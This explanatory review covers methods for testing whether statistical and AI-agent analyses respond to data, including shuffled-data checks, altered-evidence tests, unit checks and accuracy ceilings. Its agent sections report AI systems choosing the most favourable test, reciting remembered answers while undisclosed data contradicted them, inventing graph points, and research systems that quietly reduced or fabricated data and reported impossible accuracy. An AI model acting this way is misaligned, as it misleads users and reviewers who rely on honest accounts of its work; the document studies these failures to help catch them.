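*Controversy in statistical analysis of functional magnetic resonance imaging data* (Brown and Behrmann, 2017) introduced an exchange of letters about the study. Cox and colleagues, who maintain AFNI, called the study's conclusions "unnecessarily alarmist". They noted that most rates were 20% to 40% at the lenient threshold and 5% to 15% at the strict one, and that the permutation test had also reached 40%. Eklund and colleagues agreed that highlighting the 70% figure had given too pessimistic a view. Both sides agreed that a 15-year-old bug in AFNI, which had attracted much of the press coverage, had only a small effect. In one example, fixing it lowered the rate from 31.0% to 27.1%.

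Flandin and Friston (2017), in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, defended the method used in SPM. They argued that its formulas are approximations for high thresholds, so failure at low thresholds was to be expected. With the strict threshold and voxels closer to their original size, they got acceptable error rates when comparing two groups. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017), in a commentary on *Cluster failure*, also found that the results depend heavily on the voxel size that researchers choose during processing.

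Flandin and Friston also questioned whether the scans were null. Everyone had the same made-up task timing, so any change that occurred at the same moments in every scan could look like a response. Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, tested this by giving each person a different random timing, and the false-positive rates did not fall. They did find that some scans contained a consistent signal from a large vein, which could match the made-up tasks by chance. After they cleaned the scans and used a two-sided test, the permutation test's false-positive rate for single groups fell to about 5%, but FSL's standard test still gave too many false positives. The critics were partly right about single groups, but a signal that everyone shares cancels out when two groups are compared, so it can't explain why the cluster formulas failed there too.

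### AI agents on shuffled data

In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to an AI agent. They gave GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI coding agent now about a year old, eleven data sets from published research, each with a yes-or-no question. The agent analysed the data and answered with a score from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). It did this 100 times with the real data and 100 times after the researchers shuffled every column separately.

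Each run also included one of five changes that should not affect the answer: irrelevant extra columns, generic column names, swapped column names, a statement that the answer was probably yes, or a statement that it was probably no. Swapping the names arguably doesn't belong in this group, since a person who trusted the names would also analyse the wrong columns.

The results had to pass two checks:

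- **The Yes check:** the average score on the real data must be significantly above 50.
- **The Overlap check:** the scores on real and shuffled data must differ clearly. If *f* and *g* are the two distributions of scores, their overlap is ∫ min(*f*(*x*), *g*(*x*)) d*x*, which is 0 if they are completely separate and 1 if they are identical. It must be below 0.2.

| Question | Mean score, real data | Mean score, shuffled data | Overlap | Checks passed |
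|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking teachers get higher ratings? | 70 | 7 | 0.00 | Both |
| Do humans lose more teeth than other primates? | 94 | 27 | 0.02 | Both |
| Do referees give more red cards to darker-skinned footballers? | 64 | 23 | 0.05 | Both |
| Do age, sex and help affect how well chimpanzees crack nuts? | 70 | 30 | 0.07 | Both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 53 | 30 | 0.10 | Both |
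| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 56 | 17 | 0.28 | Yes only |
| Do group size and location affect which monkeys win a contest? | 30 | 25 | 0.54 | Neither |
| Do people take fewer precautions against hurricanes with feminine names? | 28 | 21 | 0.55 | Neither |
| Does a simplified web page help people with dyslexia read faster? | 21 | 25 | 0.68 | Neither |
| Do people with children have fewer affairs? | 21 | 30 | 0.75 | Neither |
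| Does children's reliance on others' choices vary with culture and age? | 34 | 32 | 0.84 | Neither |

In the five cases where the agent failed both checks, it usually answered no, which may be correct. But a user normally runs an agent only once and could be misled by a yes, since at least one run on the real data gave a yes for each of the eleven questions.

The agent sometimes answered yes on shuffled data. In one run on the question about affairs, 25.7% of people without children and 24.7% of people with children had reported an affair. The p-value of 0.78 gave no evidence of a difference, but the agent concluded that children reduce affairs and gave a score of 80. In other runs, it tried several tests and relied on the most favourable one. With the shuffled chimpanzee data, it tested age, sex and help, found p = 0.012 for sex alone, and answered with a weak yes of 60. When there are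 no real effects, at least one of three independent tests will give a p-value below 0.05 about 14% of the time.

Rewolinski and colleagues also simulated outcomes in which the other columns explained 0%, 1% or 10% of the variation, with 25 runs at each level. At 0%, every data set failed both checks. Scores generally rose as the signal grew, except on two questions where the simulated effect was in the opposite direction to the one in the question. The agent had no single threshold, but its average answer was yes at 1% for the footballer and mortgage data sets. This is unsurprising in large data sets, because a single variable that explains 1% of the variation becomes statistically significant at about 400 rows. A user who cares only about larger effects can use the 1% data as the null instead. When Rewolinski and colleagues did so, the footballer and mortgage data sets no longer passed both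 checks.

Passing both checks shows that the agent responded to something in the data, but it may still have misinterpreted what it found. For example, schools with fewer students per teacher may do better because they are in richer districts. Shuffling every column removes that pattern too, so an agent that mistook the effect of wealth for that of staffing could still pass. Rewolinski and colleagues suggest that future work use shuffles that preserve the links between explanatory variables. Shuffling only the outcome column would do this, though it would not settle what caused the original pattern. The data sets are also public, so the agent may have remembered some of the findings. Agents sometimes keep an answer even after a tester has removed the evidence for it.

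Asking a second agent to judge each run was a poor substitute for repeating the analysis. The agent reviewed the run and estimated how many of 100 similar analyses would score higher. Its estimates correlated only weakly with the actual share, at 0.34 for real data and 0.18 for shuffled data. Most fell between 30 and 70, whatever the true figure.

The full experiment took 2,200 runs, but most questions need far fewer. For eight of the eleven data sets, 5 to 10 runs of each kind gave the same verdict as the full 100 more than 95% of the time. The footballer question needed about 15 of each kind, the schools question more than 50, and the mortgage question about 100. Two or three runs are too few, because if they all happen to score above 50, the Yes check returns a p-value of about 0.0001 however weak the evidence is.

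## What does reproducing a published result prove if the model knows the answer?

Researchers who want to use an agent on a new question can first ask it to repeat a published study. If its result is close to the published one, they have some reason to trust it on data that nobody has analysed.

In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, public data from the CMS detector and a short request to measure how often Higgs bosons decay into pairs of tau particles. The result is a signal strength, the observed rate divided by the rate theory predicts, so 0 means no Higgs signal. The agent got 1.20 ± 1.13, and CMS had published 1.01 ± 0.41. They then used the same system to measure the Lund jet plane density, which describes how jets of particles split up, in archived data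 from ALEPH, an older CERN detector. They knew of no earlier measurement of it in electron-positron collisions, so they present the result as a candidate for others to verify.

The Higgs result agrees with the published one, but the uncertainty is so large that almost any plausible result would have. A pipeline that found no signal, and reported 0 ± 1.13, would have been only 0.8 standard errors from the CMS value. The agent's first result, 0.34 ± 1.20, agreed too. The agent then replaced an arbitrary assumption about the main background with a measurement from the data, and the result rose to 1.20. This was probably a genuine correction, since the agent had already made that measurement and left it out of the fit. But it made the change after seeing a result below the known published value, and a new measurement would have no such value to prompt a second look.

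Moreno and colleagues warn that wide error bars can make agreement look better than it is. Of the nine quantities they compared with reference values, the most informative may be the width of the Z boson, which clearly disagreed, coming out 3.4 standard errors too low. In their report, the agents traced this to an imperfect correction for events lost at some beam energies.

### A near-perfect match between the wrong genes

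*Standardizing RNA-seq Analysis of Fungal Pathogens Using BRC-Analytics and Agentic AI* (Nekrutenko, Callan and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed two published studies of *Candidozyma auris*, a drug-resistant fungus that spreads in hospitals. The researchers gave Claude Code the papers and their supplementary tables so that it could work out which samples belonged to which experiment. Standard programs then calculated how gene activity differed between strains. In four comparisons, 97% to 100% of the genes changed in the published direction, and R² (the squared correlation with the published changes) ranged from 0.89 to 0.9998.

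The papers used an older gene list, so the agent also had to match old identifiers to new ones. It first proposed pairing the genes whose changes were most similar in the two analyses. This gave an R² of 0.9996, but only 2 of the 203 pairs were the same gene. This method almost guarantees a good match because it uses the published values to choose which genes to compare. With thousands of genes, some gene will have a change close to any published value. Nekrutenko and colleagues found the error using an official conversion table. The correct pairs had a lower R², 0.94.

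Failing to match a published number is also weak evidence of a mistake. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, gave Claude Opus 4.7 the papers and data for 180 studies. It reached the published conclusion in 80% of the 169 studies for which it produced a usable estimate. Its effect size was within 0.05 standard deviations of the published one in only 24%, partly because some of the data came from later replications. Human analysts had also reanalysed 82 of these studies, mostly from the original data. On these 82, Claude came within 0.05 in 40% and the humans in 28%. The humans may have chosen other defensible methods, so a mismatch need not mean that anyone made a mistake.

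The model had the full papers but was told not to reuse the reported statistics. It matched 24%, far less than it would have by copying them. But it did almost as well (22%) with only the abstract, so either the methods were easy to guess or the model drew on something it had learned in training.

### Changing the data to see whether the answer changes

Unlike an instrument measuring a certified sample, an agent may already know the result it is meant to reproduce. The paper may be in the agent's training data, or the agent may find it on the web. Moreno and colleagues' system even requires a survey of two or three published analyses before the work begins.

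Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested how much this matters. They used 18 multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, a benchmark built from published studies of gene activity in single cells. For each question, they chose a statistic in advance that determines which answer the data support. They then made three altered versions of the data files:

- **Evidence kept:** they shuffled the order of cells and genes and renamed the samples, which should not affect the answer.
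- **Evidence removed:** they deleted the relevant gene or group of cells, or made the options equal.
- **Evidence reversed:** they changed the data to support a different option.

They recalculated the statistic on every file to confirm that each change had worked. The agents had no web access and received the same instructions each time.

One question was which of four genes identifies endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The published answer is PECAM1. Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1 from one version of the data to remove the evidence, and in another swapped its values with those of PAX7, one of the other options, to reverse the evidence. All 16 runs answered PECAM1 both on the original data and after the deletion, though after the deletion three also reported that the data could not settle the question. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that the gene was missing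 and chose it anyway as "the only option left". After the swap, only five runs switched to PAX7.

To measure this across all the questions, Zhang and Li defined evidence-grounded accuracy. A correct answer counts only if the agent also changes its answer or says the data are insufficient when the evidence is removed, and picks the newly supported option when the evidence is reversed.

| Model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
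|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

The three Claude models averaged 95% accuracy with the data, 83% without any data and 41% in evidence-grounded accuracy. Shuffling and renaming changed no more answers than rerunning the agent did, so editing the data did not in itself confuse the agents. Haiku, the least accurate model, had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy, partly because it often changed its answer after a deletion without reporting anything missing.

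The agent is so often correct without data that a correct answer proves little about its analysis. Suppose a broken analysis is no more useful than having no data, so the agent falls back on what it knows. A correct answer is then only about 1.1 times (0.95/0.83) as likely from a working analysis as from a broken one.

Reading the agent's code and log does not solve the problem. Two agents could run the same code on the original data and get the same table, with PECAM1 at the top. One reports whatever gene is at the top, and the other reports PECAM1 whatever the table contains. Their answers would differ only if a change in the data put another gene at the top. On the original data, their logs and answers are identical, so no reviewer, however skilled, could tell them apart from that one run. Zhang and Li state this as a formal proposition.

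They also tested whether prior knowledge was the cause, by replacing gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the questions. These are the averages for the three Claude models:

| | Real gene names | Coded gene names |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with data | 94% | 91% |
| Correct without data | 87% | 27% |
| Followed reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

With coded names, the models could still analyse the data but could no longer answer from memory, and they followed reversed evidence far more often. A correct answer was about 3.4 times as likely with the data as without it, compared with 1.1 times when the same questions used real names.

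A biologist might reasonably distrust data that contradict well-established facts. In one reversed file, the gene for the light-sensitive protein in the eye's rod cells was most active in cone cells. Claude Sonnet 5 decided that the column was mislabelled and answered "rods" from known biology. That judgement was defensible, and Sonnet disclosed it, but most runs that kept the published answer didn't mention that the data conflicted with it. When the reversal looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, 67% of runs followed the reversed data, only slightly more than the 61% overall.

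The multiple-choice format also explains some of the failures after deletions, because an agent could reach the published answer by ruling out the other options. When Zhang and Li added the option "the provided data are insufficient", Claude models' credit for the published answer after a deletion fell from 77% to 31%. The models never chose the new option when the data were intact. All these percentages are rough because there were only 18 questions. For example, the 95% interval for how often Claude Opus 5.5 followed reversed evidence runs from 39% to 80%.

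### Fourteen matches and a shared bias

Even when an agent has not copied the answer, someone must decide how closely its result should match the published one. Zhou asked the X-ray astronomy pipeline to reproduce measurements of Cygnus X-1, a black hole that pulls gas from a companion star. *Polarized x-rays constrain the disk-jet geometry* (Krawczynski and colleagues, 2022) reported the original measurements, based on data from NASA's IXPE telescope. They included the polarization degree, which is the percentage of the X-rays that is polarized, and the polarization angle, which gives the direction of polarization. Zhou asked the agents to compare their results with the published ones without adjusting the analysis to match, and to report any difference above three standard errors ("three sigma").

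All 14 quantities agreed within three sigma. The four angles agreed closely, but all ten quantities based on the polarization degree were lower than the published ones. Here are six of them:

| Polarization degree | Pipeline | Published | Difference in sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, all energies | 3.37 ± 0.20% | 4.01 ± 0.20% | −2.29 |
| June, all energies | 3.73 ± 0.30% | 3.84 ± 0.31% | −0.25 |
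| May, 2–3 keV | 2.58 ± 0.25% | 3.5 ± 0.3% | −2.36 |
| May, 3–4 keV | 2.87 ± 0.24% | 3.5 ± 0.3% | −1.63 |
| May, 4–6 keV | 3.76 ± 0.28% | 4.7 ± 0.3% | −2.31 |
| May, 6–8 keV | 4.99 ± 0.64% | 5.8 ± 0.8% | −0.80 |

Checking each quantity against its own tolerance can easily miss a bias that all the quantities share. Suppose a bug lowers ten independent results by one sigma each. All ten will stay within three sigma about 79% of the time, but their average will typically be too low by 3.2 times its own standard error. The four energy bands in the table contain different X-rays, so their chance errors are independent. Adding their differences and dividing by √4 gives −3.55, which is outside the limit that each band passed.

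The sigma values are also too small. Zhou divided each difference by √(σ₁² + σ₂²), where σ₁ and σ₂ are the errors of the two results. This is correct for two independent observations. Here, both analyses used the same recorded X-rays, so a chance fluctuation in the data moves both results in the same direction and largely cancels out of the difference. The right divisor is

√(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2*ρ*σ₁σ₂),

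where *ρ* is the correlation between the errors. For the overall May value, the difference is 2.3 sigma if *ρ* is 0, 3.2 if it is 0.5 and 7.2 if it is 0.9. Zhou does not report *ρ*, but it is probably high for two analyses of the same X-rays. A tester who reruns an analysis on the same data should base the tolerance on how much reasonable choices of method change the result, which is often much less than the statistical error.

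The pipeline reported the offset as systematic but did not find its cause. A companion paper traced it to the way the analysis weights individual X-rays. The weighting may be a legitimate difference in method, but a bug that lowered the May value by the same 16% would also have passed. Zhou ran the request six more times with two sets of models, but every run still gave low polarization degrees. The agents could see the published values throughout and still reported different ones, which is some evidence that they did not copy.

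### When the published answer is wrong

A faithful reproduction also copies the original's mistakes. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Idaho National Laboratory used agents to simulate tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that serves as fusion fuel. Claude Opus 4.6 had to implement a published model of how tritium escapes from an irradiated ceramic. Radiation creates defects that trap tritium, and heat repairs the defects and frees the tritium. The model's original paper was unclear about the term for this repair, and the agent left it out. The simulation then trapped too much tritium and did not respond properly to the repair of defects. The automated checks alone did not find the omission, but human review and further testing did. A tester who compared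 the code only with the original paper's equations might have missed it too.

Errors can also enter the reference data while they are being collected for the check. In a second project, Bhave and colleagues asked an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to read measured values off a published graph. It captured some of the trends but skipped some points and invented others, without indicating any uncertainty. The team had to redo the work by hand.

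Zhang and Li found 22 questions that a single statistic could decide, but dropped four because the original data did not support the published answer. For one question, the gene was missing from the files. For another, the published answer named BCAN as the marker of a type of brain cell, but OLIG1, another option, marked those cells more strongly. An agent that recited the paper would score higher on such questions than one that analysed the data correctly.

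The published answer can also be open to interpretation. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an agent repeat published work on what individual parts of language models do. One study had labelled a part as attending to the previous token (roughly, the previous word), but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When the team checked 150 text samples, the previous token received the most attention in only 42%, so the agent's disagreement with the study was not clearly an error. The team also found signs that the model had memorized at least one of the six published analyses and could guess others from superficial clues.

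### Making recall less useful

The easiest precaution is to ask the model for the result before giving it any data. A later match proves little if the model can already give the published answer, and a model that fails this check may still have seen the paper. *FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark of optimization problems drawn from published papers, tests whether models can recall details of those papers. It treats recall as a sign of familiarity, not as proof that a model used its memory on the task, and it does not take a failure to recall as proof that the model never saw the paper. Excluding every task that any model seemed to remember left 74 of 180. In Wu and colleagues' eye study, the model could recall the published number of eyes, but its analyses still reported a different number.

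Altering the data is the most direct test. A laboratory could check the fungus reanalysis by swapping the labels of two strains, which should reverse the sign of every change in gene activity. Some alterations take much more work. Zhang and Li built and verified each of theirs by hand, and every version needed a full run of the agent. They also had to remove clues from the files. During development, one agent discovered a swap from an old file name stored inside a compressed file.

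If the agent saves a script that calculates the final number, the tester can run that script on altered data without rerunning the agent. This shows whether the number depends on the data, but not whether the agent would have written the same script without knowing the answer. The final Higgs script could pass this test even if the published value had influenced the choice of background estimate.

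Hiding names is easier to apply to many questions, but the tester has to remove every column that could reveal them. One study remained recognizable from its description alone, and the models answered its question correctly 80% of the time without data. Hiding names also keeps the agent from using knowledge a good analyst would rely on. For example, biologists identify damaged cells by looking for high activity in mitochondrial genes, and an agent can't do this without knowing which genes are mitochondrial.

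A tester can instead choose a result published after the model's training cutoff. This requires no changes to the files, but the agent must have no web access, and the result stops being new when the next model comes out. A recent result can also be easy to guess. For example, PECAM1 is such a well-known marker of endothelial cells that a model could give the right answer for a tendon study it had never seen.

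An unpublished result gives better protection against recall, but a research team must first complete the analysis and keep it secret, and other scientists will not yet have checked it. Simulated data avoid the wait. In the sealed worlds of HEP-Ex-Bench, for example, the Higgs boson's mass can differ from the published value. Zhang and Li also used four synthetic genetics problems, in which the models had little to recall. When they reversed the data, the Claude models' answers changed to match about as often as their answers agreed across two runs on the same data. But even Claude Opus 5.5, the most accurate of them, got only 42% right on the original synthetic data, compared with 98% on the questions from published studies.

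## Can units and rough estimates expose a wrong number?

A tester can check the units and rough size of most answers even with no published result, simulation or reference sample to compare them with. A mass, for example, must come out in units of mass and have a believable value. Both checks are quick enough to run on every result.

### Numbers that carry their units

The basic rule of dimensional analysis is that two quantities can be added, subtracted or compared only if they have the same dimension, such as length or time. Multiplication and division can combine any dimensions and produce a new one. Dividing a length by a time, for example, gives a speed. A formula that breaks the rule is wrong whatever numbers go into it.

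*Phys* (Kate, Ore and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from real robot code. The program should calculate a distance as √(*x*² + *y*²), but it calculates √(*x*² + *y* + *y*). If *x* is 3 metres and *y* is 4, it returns 4.1 instead of 5, a believable result. If *y* is 2, it returns the right answer because 2 + 2 equals 2 × 2, so a known-answer test with that value would pass. The code compiles because the computer stores both metres and square metres as plain numbers.

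Unit-aware software attaches a unit to each number and checks every operation. The Python libraries Pint and astropy.units do this while the program runs. The language F# and the C++ library Boost.Units do it beforehand, which also catches mistakes in code that no test happens to reach. These lines use astropy to estimate the mass of a galaxy from its rotation (a kiloparsec, or kpc, is about 3,260 light-years):

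```python
from astropy import units as u
from astropy.constants import G

v = 150 * u.km / u.s        # rotation speed
r = 30 * u.kpc              # distance from the centre

v + r                       # UnitConversionError
(v * r / G).to(u.Msun)      # UnitConversionError: v must be squared
(v**2 * r / G).to(u.Msun)   # 1.57e11 solar masses
```

The program would stop at the first error if it were run as a script. The second error appears only because the code includes a conversion to solar masses. Without it, the line would return a number with a strange unit and no warning.

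The library also converts between units of the same dimension, such as kilometres and kiloparsecs. This prevents the mistake of mixing units such as joules and calories in an equation without converting them. *Text2Model* (2025), which studies chemical-reactor models written by language models, covers this mistake in one of its eight categories of error.

### The Mars Climate Orbiter

A unit error led to the loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) explains that the spacecraft regularly fired small thrusters to slow its flywheels, and each firing changed its course slightly. Ground software calculated the impulse (force multiplied by time) and wrote it to a file for the navigators. The specification required newton-seconds, but the software wrote pound-seconds. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so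 they underestimated the effect of every firing by a factor of 4.45. The firings also happened 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected.

The navigators had several warnings. Formatting faults kept them from using the files for the first four months, but within about a week of starting to use them in April 1999, they saw signs that the files understated the effect of the firings. They could not measure the full effect directly, because most of the thrust was at right angles to the line of sight from Earth and their Doppler measurements showed only motion along that line. Later, estimates based on Doppler data alone consistently put the spacecraft's path closer to Mars than the other estimates did, and nobody resolved the disagreement.

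The spacecraft was meant to pass 226 km above Mars. In the week before arrival, the estimated altitude fell to between 150 and 170 km, and an hour before arrival it was as low as 110 km. The spacecraft could survive as low as 80 km. After correcting the units, the navigators calculated that the altitude had been 57 km.

The spacecraft's own software used the right units and sent the velocity changes it calculated to Earth. The navigators did not know this until long after launch, and the board says an early comparison with the tracking data might have revealed the error.

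A units library in the navigators' program would not have caught the error, because the file contained numbers without units and the program would have labelled them newton-seconds, following the specification. A known-answer check on the whole chain would have caught it, because a tester who entered a firing with an impulse of 100 newton-seconds would have seen about 22.5 in the file. The board found no sign that anyone had completed an end-to-end test of this software. NASA's *The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap* (2009) adds that neither the programmers nor the testers had used the specification properly.

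### How common are unit errors?

Robot software provides some of the best counts of unit inconsistencies, because many robots use standard message formats that specify the units. *Phriky-Units* (Ore, Detweiler and Elbaum, 2017) describes a tool that uses these formats to trace units through a program without requiring the programmer to add labels. About 87% of its high-confidence reports were real inconsistencies. The tool found at least one inconsistency in 211 of 3,484 public code repositories, or 6%. This is an undercount, because the tool can trace only variables connected to the standard messages.

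A real inconsistency in units is not always a bug. Canelas, Tabor and colleagues, in *Is it a Bug?*, inspected 180 mismatches flagged by the tool Phys and found that only a minority were ordinary programming errors such as typos. Many were deliberate. For example, a robot with two independently driven wheels turns by running them at different speeds, which programmers often calculate by subtracting a turning rate from a forward speed. The two quantities have different dimensions, but the calculation is standard practice and the robot works. Rejecting every analysis with a flagged mismatch would therefore produce many false alarms.

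Language models make unit errors. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026), a Mistral model got 301 of 1,000 unit-conversion questions wrong, even after allowances for formatting. Of those 301 answers, 265 were off by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000. This would happen if, for example, the model calculated a length in millimetres but labelled it as metres. Both units measure length, so dimensional analysis would not catch the mistake.

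Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, studied how models compare quantities such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. The models seemed to rely more on separate cues from the number and the unit than on converting the quantities to a common scale, and they made more mistakes when the quantities were close. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, asked 13 models to finish partial solutions to school mathematics problems. When the partial solution switched units correctly, such as from minutes to seconds, even mid-sized models lost more than 5% of their accuracy.

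These studies tested models that converted units in their own text. An agent can avoid much of the risk by writing code that converts units with a library. Unit errors are also a small part of the problem in some fields. In *CMPhysBench* (2025), a set of problems about the physics of solids and liquids, unit and dimension errors made up less than 2% of the models' errors, though some may have counted as inconsistent notation instead. Misused concepts, which can still produce an answer with the right units, made up 52% to 67% of the errors for GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, all now old models.

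### Mistakes that units cannot reveal

Dimensional analysis cannot detect a wrong factor that has no unit. If an agent leaves the ½ out of the formula for kinetic energy, ½*mv*², the answer is twice the correct value but still in joules. The factor of about 100,000 in CMBAgent's Task 10 also had no unit.

Unit checks can miss errors in angles because a radian is a ratio of two lengths and so has no dimensions. An ordinary sine function expects radians, so if an agent passes it 30 for an angle of 30 degrees, it returns −0.99 instead of 0.5. Both Pint and astropy prevent this error if the angle carries its unit. But Pint treats a radian as the pure number 1, so it will add an angle to a ratio, and it converts 60 revolutions per minute to 6.28 hertz instead of 1. Astropy treats the radian as a separate unit and raises an error if a program tries to add the two.

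Some quantities share a dimension but mean different things. Torque, the twisting effect of a force, is measured in newton-metres, and a joule of energy is also one newton-metre. A unit-conversion library will therefore convert a torque of 10 newton-metres to 10 joules without raising an error.

Units can also disappear when data moves between programs. NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical arrays, has an `asarray` function that turns an astropy quantity into bare numbers. Astropy gives no warning, though Pint does. Saving a table as plain text usually loses the units too, unless the column headings include them. It is safer for code to name the unit whenever it extracts bare numbers. For example, `distance.to_value(u.km)` gives the distance in kilometres whatever unit the agent used before.

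*Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (Yuan and Ramanathan, 2026) reports large errors in a unitless quantity. The system it describes reads published limits on how strongly dark matter can interact with ordinary matter, usually from graphs, and converts them to a common form. One source paper plotted the square of an interaction strength. Both the strength and its square are pure numbers, so no units library can distinguish them. Sometimes both the language model and the conversion code took the square root, and sometimes neither did. Either mistake turned a correct reading of the graph into a result that was wrong by about eight powers of ten.

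They fixed this by telling the model to report values exactly as plotted and leaving every conversion to one reviewed piece of code. That code also checks the size of its input. These numbers are tiny, so their squares are far smaller still. If the model labels its values as squared but they are too large to be squares, the code does not take another square root. In one case, this check prevented an error of a factor of a million.

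Yuan and Ramanathan's scoring program converts the extracted curve and the reference curve with the same code, so a wrong factor that multiplies both has no effect on the difference between them, and comparing the curves could not reveal it.

### Hard limits and rough estimates

Some results are impossible whatever the data. The grading instructions in *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (2026), a benchmark for models that solve engineering problems, call for a heavy penalty on any solution with a negative mass, a temperature below absolute zero or a heat engine that beats the Carnot limit. The Carnot limit, the highest efficiency physics allows, is 1 − *T*<sub>cold</sub>/*T*<sub>hot</sub>, with both temperatures in kelvin. An engine running between 300 K and 600 K cannot exceed 50% efficiency. If an agent uses the same temperatures in Celsius, 27 and 327, it gets a limit of 92% and will accept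 an impossible engine, so the tester should calculate the limit separately.

A rough estimate can rule out some answers even where there is no absolute limit. Rawat and Flek gave CMBAgent measurements of how fast the galaxy NGC 3198 rotates at different distances from its centre, and asked it to estimate the mass of the galaxy's halo, the cloud of dark matter around it. In five runs, its answers ranged from 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>12.9</sup> solar masses, compared with a published value of 10<sup>11.97</sup>, or about 9 × 10<sup>11</sup>. Every answer was off by more than a factor of five, and the agent flagged none of them.

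For an object in a circular orbit, the mass inside the orbit is roughly *v*²*r*/*G*, where *v* is the object's speed, *r* the orbit's radius and *G* the gravitational constant. With round figures for this galaxy of 150 km/s at 30 kpc, the code above gives about 1.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> solar masses. The whole halo should contain at least the dark matter inside that radius. Even if stars and gas made up half the mass there, a halo of 10<sup>10</sup> would be eight times too light. A rough estimate is enough to show this, because it would fall only to 9 × 10<sup>10</sup> if the speed and radius were both 20% too high.

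The estimate cannot rule out the highest answer, because most of a halo's mass can lie beyond 30 kpc. The agent used a standard halo model with two parameters, the total mass and the concentration, which describes how tightly the mass gathers towards the centre. Under this model, two very different halos have nearly the same mass inside 30 kpc:

| Halo | Total mass (solar masses) | Concentration | Share within 30 kpc | Mass within 30 kpc |
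|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 9 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 6.8 | 17% | 1.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> |
| Like the agent's highest answer | 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 2 | 2% | 1.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> |

The rotation speed at 30 kpc therefore does little to show which is right. A limit on the concentration would have helped, because the two runs with the highest masses gave concentrations below 2, which Rawat and Flek consider unphysical, and a third run gave about 30, the highest value its settings allowed.

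### A ceiling on accuracy

Statistics can also set limits. Suppose a test set has yes-or-no labels, and someone flips 20% of them at random. A program that always gives the true answer will now agree with only 80% of the labels. If a program is right about the true answers a share *a* of the time, its expected score is

0.8*a* + 0.2(1 − *a*) = 0.2 + 0.6*a*,

which cannot exceed 80%.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, used this ceiling to test Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine-learning research and write papers about it. The systems had to work out a hidden rule that accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes. The researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels and ran each system 20 times. They expected a score well above the ceiling to mean that the system had peeked at the test labels.

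The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three runs and 97.5% in another. But Luo and colleagues found no peeking in the code of either system. Instead, the systems had sometimes used only part of the data or made up new data, and their papers did not always disclose this. Luo and colleagues think the systems' internal feedback favoured quick ways to get a high score. They identified seven runs with replaced or reduced data:

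| System | Ceiling | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | 80% | 100% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 80% | 100% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 70% | 100% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 70% | 97.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 80% | 80.3% |
| Agent Laboratory | 70% | 71.0% |
| Agent Laboratory | 70% | 66.0% |

The ceiling clearly exposes only the first four runs. With 10,000 test items, chance shifts the share of flipped labels by about 0.4 percentage points, so 80.3% is unremarkable and 71.0% is borderline. The last run used made-up data and still scored below the ceiling. A score above the ceiling doesn't show what went wrong, so Luo and colleagues had to read the code to find out.

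The ceiling applies only if the labels were flipped at random. If the errors were predictable, for instance because one careless person had labelled all the blurry images, a program could learn the pattern and legitimately score higher.

### When the surprising answer is right

A tester has to decide how far a result may differ from a rough estimate. Suppose the tester accepts any result within a factor of *w* of the estimate, and a mistake multiplies the true value by *k*. The true value could be at the bottom of the accepted range, so the mistake is certain to push the result out of the range only if *w* is less than √*k*.

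| Mistake | Size of error (*k*) | Largest *w* that always catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Milligrams for grams | 1,000 | 32 |
| Degrees for radians | 57.3 | 7.6 |
| Decimal point off by one place | 10 | 3.2 |
| Pounds of force for newtons | 4.45 | 2.1 |
| Missing factor of 2 | 2 | 1.4 |

A range that accepts results up to thirty times above or below the estimate still catches every mix-up of milligrams and grams. To be sure of catching the orbiter's error, the tester would have to reject any result more than about twice the estimate or less than about half of it. That narrower range would also exclude a real discovery three times as large as expected.

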